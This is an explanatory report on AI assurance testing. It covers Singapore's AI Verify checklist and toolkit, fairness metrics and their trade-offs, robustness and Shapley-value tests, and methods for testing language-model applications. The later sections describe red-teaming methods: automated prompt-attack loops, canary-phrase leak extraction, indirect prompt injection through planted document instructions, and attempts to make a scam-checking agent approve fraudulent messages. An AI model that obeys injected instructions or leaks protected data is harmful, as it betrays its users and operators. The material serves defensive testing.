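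The main difference is that a team can answer the questions in ALTAI, a tool for reflection, without attaching a document to each one. That makes ALTAI well suited to the early stages of a project, when there is little to document and the design can still change. Singapore's version is more useful to outsiders because each Yes refers to evidence they could ask to see.

German organisations have gone further in grading. The research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published an assessment catalogue in 2021 that covers six areas, including fairness, reliability and data protection. The assessor first rates the need for protection in each area as low, medium or high. A low rating needs only a justification. For a medium or high rating, the developer sets targets, measurable where possible, documents the measures taken to reach them, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. A hotel chatbot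 and a cancer screening tool would therefore go through very different assessments. Singapore's checklist uses largely the same items for both and relies on the company to mark some as Not Applicable.

While the catalogue grades the need for protection, a 2020 proposal by the AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, grades the system itself from A to G, like the energy label on a fridge. The assessor answers each question from a ranked list. For example, the answers on whether the origin of data is documented range from full logging to none. The assessor then combines the answers into a letter for each value, such as transparency. The group leaves the question of whether a grade is good enough to a separate judgement about risk, so a C might be acceptable for a music recommender but not for a parole tool.

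Ranked answers can describe a half-finished incident process, which Yes or No cannot, and they let buyers compare products quickly. But someone has to decide how much each answer counts, and a single letter grade can hide a serious weakness behind several strengths, as Canada's impact score can. Singapore avoids that problem by not combining its answers into a score, so a buyer has to read more than a hundred of them.

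### Do documents show anything about behaviour?

A company could answer Yes to every process check and still run a harmful system. A hospital might have an AI policy, trained staff, a risk assessment and an incident plan while its chatbot tells patients the wrong time to stop eating before surgery. The documents would not reveal the error. They are also usually cheaper to produce than a better system, so a company that mainly wants a good report has an incentive to write more of them. Singapore seems to accept part of this objection, since the AI Verify Foundation devoted its 2025 pilot to technical testing of applications already in use.

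The best reply is that documents can cover what tests miss. A test shows how one version of a system responded to the inputs someone tried. Suppose the chatbot passes its tests in March, the advice on fasting changes in June, and a patient then arrives for surgery having eaten. If the hospital has followed item 3.4.1, it has a log of the chatbot's inputs and outputs. Items 3.1.1 and 8.2.1 give it a record of the model version and the sources of its data. Staff can use these records to trace the answer to an outdated leaflet, correct it, and warn other patients who received the same advice. Without logs, they would have to guess what the chatbot told each patient, even if its test results were excellent.

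This reply works well for items about records and responsibilities, but less well where a document replaces a measurement. Under item 6.3.1, for example, a company is supposed to review what might make its system inaccurate and whether that could cause damage. The evidence is a model card, a short description of a model's uses, risks and limitations. A company can write one without finding out how often the system is wrong.

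A Yes is also reliable only if the documents are true and people act on them. An incident plan that nobody has rehearsed satisfies the checklist as well as one that staff practise every month. External auditors, whom the Foundation lists among the framework's intended users, could interview staff or compare the plan with what happened in a real incident. Nobody outside the company does this in a self-assessment, so a Yes there deserves much less weight.

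### Uptake

Singapore's official figures mostly concern membership of the Foundation. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* lists seven premier members, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, and more than 60 general members, apparently as of the Foundation's launch in June 2023. The Foundation had more than 100 members by 1 November 2023, according to the official slides. Members join to develop and promote AI testing, so these figures do not show how many have completed the checklist.

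There is less evidence that companies actually use the framework. Ten companies tried the pilot or commented on it. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Toolkit* page carries testimonials from Dell and from X0PA, one of those ten. Both praise the software that accompanies the framework, but a promotional page is unlikely to quote dissatisfied users. *MCI's Response to PQ on Encouraging Companies to Enrol*, the Ministry of Communications and Information's answer to a parliamentary question, describes AI Verify as voluntary. Companies can run the assessment on their own premises and keep the results to themselves, so the government may not know how many have finished it.

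## Testing predictive models for fairness, robustness and explainability

The AI Verify Foundation provides the AI Verify toolkit, software that runs the checklist's technical tests of predictive models for fairness, robustness and explainability. The tester decides what to measure and on which data, so the numerical results are not necessarily more conclusive than a Yes on a process check.

### Running the AI Verify toolkit

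A tester uploads the model as a file and a dataset of past cases whose true outcomes are known. For a hiring model, each row might contain an applicant's experience, test score and gender, and whether the applicant was actually qualified. The tester also names the sensitive features, such as gender and race, and supplies background data for the explainability test, as described in the AI Verify Foundation's manual page *7 provide test args*.

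The toolkit runs cases through the model and examines the predictions, without looking at the model's internal workings. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, version 2.0 can test models that work with tables or images. The toolkit needs the model file, so a company that only accesses a supplier's model over the internet would need the supplier's cooperation to test it.

The results go into a report with bar charts and short explanations. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is an example for a mock model that predicts whether a borrower will default. All three tests "ran successfully", meaning only that the software completed them. In the fairness test, the largest gap between the two genders was 0.04, and the company has to decide whether that is negligible.

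### Measuring fairness in a hiring model

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and a model selects some of them for interview. Group A has 600 applicants, 240 of them qualified. The model selects 180, including 156 who are qualified. Group B has 400 applicants, 120 of them qualified, and the model selects 84, including 78 who are qualified.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
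| Selection rate | Selected ÷ all applicants | 180/600 = 30% | 84/400 = 21% |
| True positive rate | Qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 156/240 = 65% | 78/120 = 65% |
| False positive rate | Unqualified but selected ÷ all unqualified | 24/360 = 6.7% | 6/280 = 2.1% |
| Positive predictive value | Qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 156/180 = 87% | 78/84 = 93% |

Three common definitions of fairness draw on these figures:

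- The selection-rate ratio, or impact ratio, is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one. Here it is 21/30 = 0.70, and full equality would be 1.
- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, or P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B). The model meets this exactly.
- Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values, or P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B). The model misses this by six percentage points.

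The ratio of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. Four US agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), describes it as a rule of thumb and not a legal definition, according to MLJAR's *Machine Learning Fairness*, a software vendor's guide.

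The guidelines are now losing their official backing. In June 2026, the Justice Department found them inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, according to the law firm NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The government's personnel office removed them from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July. The EEOC also plans to rescind them, and its agenda projected a final action in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The ratio is still easy to calculate and explain, and New York City's bias audits of hiring software use it.

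### Why the measures conflict

The two groups have different base rates: 40 per cent of applicants in group A are qualified, against 30 per cent in group B. If q is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

selection rate = TPR × q + FPR × (1 − q)

For group A this is 0.65 × 0.40 + 0.067 × 0.60 = 0.30, and for group B it is 0.65 × 0.30 + 0.021 × 0.70 = 0.21.

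If both groups had the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), their selection rates would differ by (TPR − FPR) × (q in group A − q in group B), where q is the base rate, the share of the group that is qualified. When base rates differ, this gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, which means the model selects unqualified applicants at the same rate as qualified ones. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general version, for models that give people scores, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). With unequal base rates, a model that gives both groups the same average score cannot also give qualified people the same average score in each group and unqualified people the same average score in each group. Such a model also cannot be calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 in each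 group are qualified.

Predictive parity has the same problem. The positive predictive value is TPR × q divided by the selection rate, so a group with a larger share of qualified applicants gets a higher value even if the model's error rates are the same in both groups. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states the general result, crediting Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) and Chouldechova (2016). A model cannot have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equally reliable predictions for both groups unless base rates are equal or it separates the two classes perfectly.

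Equal opportunity on its own is less demanding, because it ignores what happens to unqualified applicants. The company could equalise selection rates and keep both true positive rates at 65 per cent by interviewing another 36 unqualified people from group B. But then 15 per cent of group B's unqualified applicants would be interviewed, compared with 6.7 per cent of group A's, and only 65 per cent of the people selected from group B would be qualified. Many employers would object, and so might unqualified applicants in group A.

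People can also misuse the theorems as an excuse, because they show that some gap is unavoidable here but not that it has to be this large. The model wrongly selects a smaller share of unqualified applicants from group B than from group A. If these false positive rates were equal, the model would select about 24 per cent of group B, and the ratio would rise to 0.81, just enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

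### Choosing a metric and recording the reason

The toolkit includes a decision tree to help the system's owner choose a fairness metric. The tester first describes the case in its own terms, following the AI Verify Foundation's *9 select fairness metrics using fainess tree*: the opportunity at stake (an interview), the people who should receive it and the people who should not. The AI Verify Foundation's *use fairness tree* then has three questions:

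1. Is fairness mainly about equal representation, wrong predictions or correct predictions?
2. Which outcome matters most, such as qualified people receiving the opportunity or unqualified people receiving it?
3. Does the final decision depend heavily on the model?

The guide uses a job-application model as an example. Its hypothetical tester cares most about correct predictions and qualified people getting the job, and a human takes part in the decision. These choices and the human's role lead to parity in true positive rates as the fairness measure, which the hiring model above satisfies perfectly. A tester who started with equal representation as the goal would presumably compare selection rates instead, and the same model would do much worse on that measure.

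The tester documents the reasons for each answer, and item 7.5.1 of the checklist requires evidence of how the company chose its metric. For the hiring model, a useful record would state that recruiters review every shortlist, that the company worries most about qualified people missing an interview, and that it chose true positive rates for these reasons. It would also give the 0.70 ratio and explain why the company accepts it. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether the company chose the metric on principle or because the model happened to pass.

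The toolkit calculates ten metrics in a single run, so a tester could choose among them after seeing the results. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Tests*, the instructions for version 2.0, the tester selects the fairness tree while building the report, after the test has finished. Making a dated record of the choice before running the test would be a simple safeguard.

The guide also seems to swap two definitions. It defines false negative rate parity by the errors among people who are actually negative, but those errors are false positives. In the hiring example, the false negative rates are equal at 35 per cent, while group A's false positive rate is three times group B's. A tester who used the guide to interpret the chart could report the opposite of what the model does.

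### India's fairness score

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a government agency for telecom standards, combines several metrics into a score. The project began with a 2022 consultation on a voluntary assessment (Digital Policy Alert), and TEC issued a draft that December, according to the Indian technology industry association nasscom (2023). The resulting standard focuses on predictive models that use tables of data.

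*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) describes a three-step fairness assessment. The assessor first uses a questionnaire to rate the risk of bias as high, medium or low. This rating helps determine what test data the system needs and how much bias is acceptable. The assessor then chooses metrics and thresholds that suit the use, and finally tests the system under various scenarios and compares the outcomes for different groups.

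Two calculations turn the results into a rating. Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, proposed them together with a certificate from a designated outside auditor. The Bias Index covers one protected attribute, such as gender, and the Fairness Score covers the whole system:

Bias Index = √[(1/n) × Σ(measured value − ideal value)²]

Fairness Score = 1 − √[(1/m) × Σ(Bias Index)²]

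Here n is the number of metrics and m the number of protected attributes. A score near 1 indicates little bias. Squaring the differences gives large gaps more weight than a simple average would.

Suppose an assessor rates the hiring model on three metrics with an ideal value of zero: the gap in selection rates (0.09), the gap in true positive rates (0), and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates (0.023). The Bias Index is 0.05, so with only one attribute the Fairness Score is 0.95, which is high even though the model fails the four-fifths rule. Adding a fourth metric, group A's selection rate divided by group B's, minus 1 (0.43), lowers the score to 0.78, even though this metric uses the same two selection rates as the first. The score therefore means little without a list of the metrics used to calculate it.

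*Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents open-source software that applies the standard and produces a report for certification. The researchers tested it on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants often used to study bias. The software compares a system with a "fair" baseline model, which the researchers trained under fairness constraints, whereas Agarwal and colleagues compare a system with ideal values.

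The paper describes the baseline as the closest to parity, but its table contradicts this. A second model, trained on race without any constraints, is closer to zero on all five metrics, with a gap in true positive rates of 0.09 compared with the baseline's 0.23. If the Bias Index were measured against ideal values, the baseline would score 0.38 and the supposedly biased model 0.18. Because the index is instead measured against the baseline, the baseline gets a perfect zero and the fairer model is penalised for differing from it. Agarwal is an author of all three papers and works for the government department behind the standard, so there is little independent evidence on how well the ratings work.

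### When the test data mislead

A carefully chosen metric can still give the wrong answer if the data are poor, often because subgroups are small. The toolkit can compare combinations of features, such as married women with married men, which may reveal problems that neither feature shows alone. But two genders, five ethnic groups, three age bands and a yes-or-no question on disability make 60 combinations. If 1,000 people apply, each combination has about 17 applicants on average, and one might include only four qualified people.

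When a group is small, chance alone can make a model look discriminatory. Suppose a group has four qualified applicants and the model picks two, giving a true positive rate of 50 per cent, compared with 65 per cent in other groups. A model that gave every qualified applicant a 65 per cent chance would still pick two or fewer out of four about 44 per cent of the time. Chance can also hide a real problem. The output format in the AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification* has no field for group size or margin of error, so a reader can't tell which gaps to take seriously. India's Nishpaksh does calculate confidence intervals.

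Missing group labels cause a different error. Suppose only half of group B's 120 qualified applicants state which group they belong to, and the model selects 45 of those 60 but only 33 of the other 60. The tester would measure a true positive rate of 75 per cent for group B when the real figure is 65. People who decline to answer may well differ from those who do, perhaps because they expect to be treated badly. If the company never recorded a characteristic, it cannot run the test for that characteristic. This could become more common in the United States. *The Big Ten*, by the law firm Constangy, lists a proposal on the EEOC's agenda to rescind related record-keeping requirements.

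The label for the outcome can also be wrong. *Fairness Assessor*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends equal opportunity only where the line between positive and negative outcomes is clear and free of bias. In hiring, "qualified" often means that a manager once rated someone well. If managers had wrongly marked 40 good applicants from group B as unqualified, the group would really have 160 qualified people, and the model would have found at most 84 of them. Its true positive rate would be at most 53 per cent, but the test would still show 65 per cent. Employers also rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so their records may cover only the applicants whom earlier recruiters liked.

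Combined data can mislead even when every label is right. Suppose the company is filling warehouse and office jobs, and the model selects 45 per cent of warehouse applicants and 15 per cent of office applicants from each group. In group A, 300 people apply for each type of job. In group B, 80 apply to the warehouse and 320 to the office. The model selects 180 applicants from group A and 84 from group B, as in the hiring example, so the overall ratio is 0.70 although the selection rates are identical within each job. This is a mild case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups. A technical report by ISO/IEC (2021) lists it as a source of bias, along with missing labels and unrepresentative samples. The company still shouldn't dismiss the overall figure too quickly, since it may have steered group B towards the office jobs.

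Under item 7.8.1 of Singapore's checklist, a company checks whether its training data represent the people who will use the system. The test data need the same check. A model that performs well on last year's applicants in the capital may do badly in a region where applicants' CVs list different schools and employers, and a test on the old data would not reveal the problem.

### Robustness

The robustness test compares a model's accuracy on the original data with its accuracy on altered data. The hiring model is right about 844 of the 1,000 applicants, counting the qualified people it selects and the unqualified people it rejects. If it were right about only 700 after small changes to the applicants' details, its accuracy would fall from 84.4 to 70 per cent.

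The toolkit searches for changes that cause mistakes, using a boundary attack. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox*, the software first adds enough noise to a case to make the model get it wrong. It then reduces the noise step by step while keeping the answer wrong, until the altered case is close to the original. The test therefore comes closer to measuring how the model performs in the worst case than how it handles everyday typing errors.

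In the Foundation's sample report, a mock model's accuracy falls from 50 to 26 per cent when its inputs are disturbed, and the accompanying text suggests ways to make the model more robust. It does not mention that random guessing would also be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. The model was therefore useless even before its inputs were disturbed, which is a more serious problem than its lack of robustness.

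The size of the input changes matters as much as the loss of accuracy. A hiring model that reverses its decision when an applicant's experience drops from 5 years to 4.9 is fragile, but a model that reverses it when experience drops to zero may be working properly. The toolkit's output includes the two accuracy figures and the number of altered cases, but not the size of the changes. The accuracy figures also aren't broken down by group, so the model could become much less accurate for group B without the tester noticing.

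The AI Verify Foundation warns that the method was designed for images and that results for tables need caution. Slightly altering a few pixels rarely changes what a picture shows, but altering a row in a table can produce an impossible applicant, or one who really is less qualified, in which case the model is right to change its answer. For image models, the Foundation's *image corruption* tests are more realistic. They add blur, snow or random noise to pictures and chart the model's accuracy, and a traffic camera will meet at least some of those conditions in use.

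### Explainability

The main explainability test calculates Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that went into it. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among players according to what each one adds.

A hiring model might use two features, experience and a test score, and give applicants an average 30 per cent chance of being qualified. It gives one applicant 80 per cent, and the tester wants to know how much each feature contributed to the extra 50 percentage points. The software keeps her experience, fills in test scores from other applicants and averages the predictions, which gives 50 per cent. Keeping only her test score and filling in other applicants' experience gives 40 per cent. The tester has to supply background data so that the software has these other values to use.

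| Order in which the features are added | Added by experience | Added by test score |
|---|---|---|
| Experience first | 50 − 30 = 20 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| Test score first | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

The order matters because the model adds extra points for having both experience and a good score. Averaging over both orders splits that bonus equally, and the two values add up to the 50 points. With eight features there are 40,320 possible orders, so software usually estimates the values. The manual recommends a sample of 100 test cases, since larger samples take longer.

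The toolkit's chart ranks features by the average size of their Shapley values across all predictions, ignoring whether they raise or lower the result. Averaging can hide features that matter a lot to a few people. A feature that shifts the prediction by 40 points for one applicant in twenty, and has no effect on the rest, averages only 2 points and would rank near the bottom of the chart.

In the sample report, the features that drive the credit model include age, gender and race. The report recommends that the company consider sharing these factors with its stakeholders or, if that would reveal confidential information, grouping them into "more generic categories which are non-sensitive". It doesn't warn about their use here, and a lender that followed its advice could end up hiding the most important finding in the chart.

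Shapley values describe what the model relies on, which may differ from what causes the outcome. A high value for experience does not show that experience makes people better at the job. Past managers may have preferred experienced applicants and rated them as qualified, and the model learned that preference. The values also depend on the comparison group. Five years of experience contribute a lot when an applicant is compared with school leavers, but very little when the comparison is with long-serving workers.

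A low value can mislead in the same way. A model that never receives an applicant's gender will show no contribution from it, but it may mark people down for career breaks, which are more common among women. The chart would then show the effect under career breaks. The fairness test could catch this if the test data include gender, so it makes sense to run the two tests together.

Rejected applicants also can't use the values to work out what to change. If a low test score lowered someone's result by 20 points, retaking the test might raise it by more or less than that, depending on how the model combines the test score with other features. Version 2.0 of the toolkit can also plot how predictions change as one feature rises. This is more helpful to applicants, but it describes only the model's response and doesn't account for how improving one feature might change others. For example, taking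 a year off to study for the test would also add a career break to the application.

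## Testing applications built on language models

Testers can compare a hiring model's selections with past records, but a chatbot's responses are harder to grade because there is often no single correct answer. IMDA's Starter Kit helps companies choose which risks to test for and explains how to run the tests.

The May 2025 draft covered four of the Starter Kit's five risks, according to a press release on PR Newswire. IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and added the fifth risk, bias in decisions. A separate kit for AI agents followed in October 2026, as the journalist Chee reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026).

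| Risk | What testers measure in the whole application | Parts to examine if the results are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Whether answers are correct, complete and supported by source documents, and whether the application declines questions outside its subject | Document search, text generation |
| Bias in decisions | Whether outcomes and errors differ between groups, and whether changing an irrelevant detail changes the decision | Model, system prompt, input filter |
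| Undesirable content | What harmful or prohibited content appears, how easily users can elicit it, and how often the application refuses legitimate requests | Filters, system prompt |
| Data leakage | Which sensitive data come out, how often and how easily, and how often the application refuses legitimate requests | Filters, system prompt |
| Adversarial prompts | How often attacks succeed, whether a user types them or a document contains them | Filters, system prompt |

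The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, can change test results considerably. *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, the testing company Resaro's account of its own work, reports that the same model could pass hallucination tests in one system and fail them in another, depending on the prompt's structure and the subject.

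### Marking a free-text answer

Checking for an exact match with the expected answer works for multiple-choice questions but rarely for sentences. Counting shared words is more flexible, but it can miss serious mistakes. If the correct advice is "stop eating six hours before surgery" and a hospital chatbot writes "two" instead of "six", five of the six words still match. A correct answer in different words would score much lower.

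For longer answers, IMDA suggests splitting the text into separate claims and checking each one. This gives two measures:

Precision = accurate claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

Completeness = accurate claims in the answer ÷ claims in the expected answer

Suppose a patient asks how to prepare for an operation. The expected answer contains eight claims. The chatbot makes five, and four of them are accurate. Its precision is 4/5, or 80 per cent, and its completeness is 4/8, or 50 per cent.

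IMDA suggests that a question-answering application might put precision first, because users can ask again if an answer is incomplete. That seems reasonable for questions about a shop's refund policy. But a patient who has never heard that some medicines are dangerous before surgery won't know to ask about them, so a hospital should probably care at least as much about completeness.

The completeness formula can also overstate how much the chatbot covered. If one of the four accurate claims is about parking and the expected answer does not mention parking, the chatbot has covered only three of the eight expected claims, or 38 per cent. Testers can avoid this by looking for each of the chatbot's claims in the expected answer, then for each expected claim in the chatbot's answer. Neither method accounts for the importance of each claim, so 80 per cent precision is misleading if the one wrong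 claim is the fasting time.

When testers have no expected answer to compare a response with, for instance because the underlying policy changes often, they can measure grounding, the share of the response's claims that the source documents support. Grounding doesn't measure whether the sources are correct, so a chatbot that accurately repeats an outdated leaflet would score 100 per cent. A summary that copies the whole source would score perfectly on both grounding and completeness, so IMDA suggests also comparing the summary's length with the source's.

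Developers can combine these measures. IMDA and the Singapore Academy of Law tested GPT-Legal, a tool that summarises court judgments, using word overlap to check its legal phrasing and a claim-based score to check its facts. Human reviewers then looked for subtler errors. The released version highlights paragraphs that have weak support in the judgment, so lawyers know where to check.

### Finding the faulty part

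The measures above are mostly for output testing, which treats the application as a closed box. Component testing examines the application's parts. Testers can run one part on its own, or switch it off and see how the results change.

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds relevant documents and the model bases its answer on them. IMDA compares this to an open-book exam, in which a student can fail by opening the wrong chapter or by misreading the right one. The remedy depends on which error occurred, because better search won't help if the model ignores the documents it is given.

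Component testing can find faults even when the answers are right. Suppose a patient asks how long to fast and the search component returns a leaflet on visiting hours. The model might still answer "six hours" from its training, and this might happen to match the hospital's advice. An output test would mark the answer as correct. If the hospital later changed its advice and updated its fasting leaflet, the chatbot would go on giving the old answer. A test of the search component would have found the fault before it misled anyone.

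To run that test, someone lists the documents the search should find for each question. Retrieval precision is the share of retrieved documents that are on the list, and retrieval recall is the share of listed documents that the search found. IMDA recommends starting with recall, because models tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant text but can't use a document they never receive. If recall is high but the answers are still poor, the cause may be too much irrelevant text.

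Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes how Singapore Airlines used both kinds of testing on the search assistant on its public website. The airline and Resaro focused on inaccurate and incomplete answers, because wrong information about travel requirements could cost the airline money and damage its reputation. A language model generated about two-thirds of their 2,800 test questions. The rest were questions from the airline's internal tests, altered to include misspellings and synonyms like those of real users.

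Resaro used a language model to split the assistant's answers and the expected answers into claims. A judge model, which is a language model that scores outputs, then checked each set of claims against the other. Resaro combined precision and recall (which it calls completeness) into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The hospital chatbot above, with scores of 80 and 50 per cent, would have an F1 score of 0.62. The F1 score does not show what went wrong, so Resaro also measured retrieval precision, retrieval recall and whether the retrieved documents supported each answer.

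The method is clear enough for other companies to copy, but Resaro did not publish the scores, so outsiders can't tell how well the assistant did. The design also leaves some doubt about the robustness results. If the unaltered questions were all synthetic and the altered ones all came from the airline's staff, a lower score on the altered questions could be due to the misspellings or to harder questions. Running each question with and without the misspellings would settle this. Resaro lists repeating runs and weighting claims by importance as future improvements.

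### Benchmarks and red teaming

A benchmark's usefulness depends on its questions. IMDA recommends questions that match the application's real task and the ways people will use it, including novices, experts and people with bad intentions. A tool for summarising patients' notes should be tested on realistic notes, not multiple-choice questions about medicine. As a rule of thumb, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more edge cases when the stakes are high.

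These sizes are enough to find common problems. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in ten, 50 randomly chosen questions will almost certainly produce at least one. If it does so for one question in a hundred, a set of 100 questions has a 37 per cent chance of missing the problem, and a set of 200 has a 13 per cent chance.

Detecting very rare failures takes an impractical number of prompts, and IMDA underestimates that number. It estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. But 10,000 random prompts would have only a 63 per cent chance of producing even one such failure, and reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000.

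Red teaming searches for these failures more directly, because testers can follow up on a suspicious answer. It also suits problems that develop over a conversation, such as a chatbot that refuses a request at first but agrees after five more messages. One useful measure is therefore the number of turns before the first unsafe reply. IMDA uses "red teaming" broadly to include testers who play ordinary, confused users as well as attackers. It recommends mixing technical experts, subject specialists and people who resemble the application's users, since each group will notice different harms.

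IMDA's largest example is an exercise on cultural bias that it ran with the organisation Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. Experts in fields such as linguistics and cultural studies came from nine countries: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. They first described how stereotypes appear in their own countries, then tested language models in their own languages.

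Biased answers were not uncommon, even to everyday requests. Gender bias was the most common type, largely in situations involving women and caregiving, followed by bias about race, religion and ethnicity, and then bias about people from capital cities and richer regions. Because red teamers search for failures and their results partly reflect what they looked for, this ranking is better evidence that these biases exist across the region than of how often ordinary users encounter them.

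Companies can automate part of this work. An attacking model writes a prompt, scores the reply and revises the prompt until it succeeds or stops. The testing firm Prism Eval used this approach to test Changi Airport's customer service chatbot for six kinds of unwanted behaviour, including misinformation and hate. Software can try far more variations than a person can, but it misses any successful attack that it scores as a failure.

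### Harmful content, leaks and attacks

A chatbot that refuses every request would never produce harmful content, so testers need to measure refusals of legitimate requests too. IMDA points to XSTest, a public benchmark with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 that a model should refuse. The results need interpreting, because a travel chatbot may rightly refuse a harmless question about history.

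The *Responsible AI Benchmark* from Singapore's Government Technology Agency takes the application into account by testing models in four roles: general chatbot, career advisor, physics tutor and job description writer. In each role, the model receives harmful prompts that use local language and references, and its score is the percentage it refuses. This score alone does not show whether a model also refuses harmless requests, such as a student's question to the physics tutor.

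Whether an answer leaks data depends on who is asking. A bank employee may be entitled to see a customer's balance, while a member of the public is not. Testers can plant a unique piece of invented text, called a canary phrase, in the application's documents and then try to extract it. If the phrase appears in an answer, the application has certainly leaked text from those documents. IMDA also distinguishes the disclosure rate, the share of attempts that reveal sensitive data, from the compliance rate, the share in which the application tries to help. If a chatbot agrees to give out a patient's address and then invents one, it has disclosed no sensitive data, but it might reveal the real address next time.

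Vulcan, a security testing company, tried to extract confidential product details from a manufacturer's internal chatbot in English and Chinese. The chatbot's safeguards could work in English and fail in Chinese, so a company that tests in only one language could miss a leak that staff using the other could trigger.

Tests with adversarial prompts measure whether someone can override the application's safeguards. The attack may come directly from the user or indirectly from a web page or file that the application reads. To test for indirect attacks, testers put harmless instructions in a document, ask an ordinary question that makes the application read the document, and check whether the application follows the instructions. Testers usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that work. They can also compare how well the application does its normal job with and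 without an attack. If a chatbot answers 90 per cent of patients' questions correctly under normal conditions but only 60 per cent under attack, the attacker has done damage even without extracting anything.

CheckMate is a volunteer-run WhatsApp service in Singapore. People send it suspicious messages, and an agent investigates them and reports back. Scammers would benefit if they could get the agent to approve a fraudulent message. AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) describes how the British testing company Advai looked for three failures: approving a harmful fake message, producing harmful content and failing to respond at all.

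| Source of the prompts | Number |
|---|---|
| PINT, a public benchmark of attacks | 300 |
| BIPIA, a public benchmark of attacks hidden in documents | 100 |
| Advai's own benchmark | 50 |
| Written by human experts | 386 |
| Generated by a language model from human examples | 380 |

With repeats, the 380 generated prompts became 1,112 queries. The service resisted a variety of attacks, which Advai attributed more to the service's design than to the choice of model. CheckMate reviews inputs and outputs separately, restricts what users can send and receive, and answers one message at a time, so an attacker has little opportunity to build up pressure over several messages. The case study does not give success rates, so it is hard to judge how many attacks succeeded.

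Advai found that the public benchmarks gave useful early insight but were not a strong indicator of overall robustness. This may be partly because PINT was designed for software that detects attacks, not for complete applications. The benchmarks also had little to do with scams. Scammers need prompts that fool the service and still produce a message that persuades the recipient, and such prompts are hard to write. Most of Advai's time went to human evaluation, which a company can't download as it can a public benchmark. It took 115 hours, compared with 16 for building the semi-automated tests and 6 for connecting to the platform.

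### Bias in decisions

Parity tests for language-model applications use the same measures as tests of predictive models, such as equal true positive rates. Testers must be able to get a clear decision from the application's text, such as "recommended" or "not recommended", and must know which decisions were correct. Perturbation tests do not require testers to know the correct decisions. Testers change a detail that should not matter, such as the gender on a CV, and check whether the decision changes.

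Suppose a tester does this with 200 CVs and 12 decisions change, a flip rate of 6 per cent. To interpret that rate, the tester needs to know the direction of the changes and how many decisions change when the same CVs are run again unaltered. If all 12 changes favour men, the tool has a problem. But if the repeat run changes 10 decisions, most of the 6 per cent is probably noise.

IMDA also recommends changing indirect clues, such as "Completed National Service", which suggests that an applicant is a Singaporean man. Testers should read the tool's explanations too, because it might recommend the applicant in both versions of a CV but cite a caring nature only when the CV says the applicant is a woman.

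The pass mark matters as well. The assurance company Asenion tested a Taiwanese firm's interview-scoring tool by attaching the same answers to candidates of different genders and races, and judged the results by the four-fifths rule. That rule allows for real differences between groups of applicants, but the answers here were identical. If a tool approved 50 per cent of the male profiles and 42 per cent of the female ones, the ratio would be 0.84, above the 0.8 threshold, and the tool would pass even though only gender could explain the gap.

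A larger test in 2026 covered a feature of JobStreet, a jobs website in the SEEK group, that tells jobseekers how well they fit an advertised job and how to stand out. AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* (2026) describes the test design. The testing company AIDX created fictional candidates in office administration, information technology and hospitality. SEEK paired the candidates with real job advertisements, ran the application and sent the outputs back to AIDX.

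For the bias test, AIDX took 10 to 15 candidates per industry and wrote 10 reworded versions of each. It then added details in five categories: race, gender and sexuality, language, employer prestige and education, producing about 5,000 profiles. The rewording is a sensible precaution because it can show how much the output changes when only the phrasing differs. The case for ignoring employer prestige when judging someone's suitability is more debatable than the case for ignoring race.

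AIDX did not test for bias by age, marital status or disability, although Singapore's fair employment guidelines cover them. The case study lists religion once as tested and once as untested.

AIDX tested for hallucination with another 100 candidates and 900 reworded profiles. It split each explanation into claims and checked them against the candidate's profile. This measures precision but not completeness, so an explanation that left out someone's best qualification could still get a perfect score. The case study describes two ways of averaging the results, which can give different scores. If one candidate's explanation has 1 correct claim out of 2 and another's has 18 out of 18, pooling the claims gives 95 per cent, while averaging the two candidates' scores gives 75 per cent.

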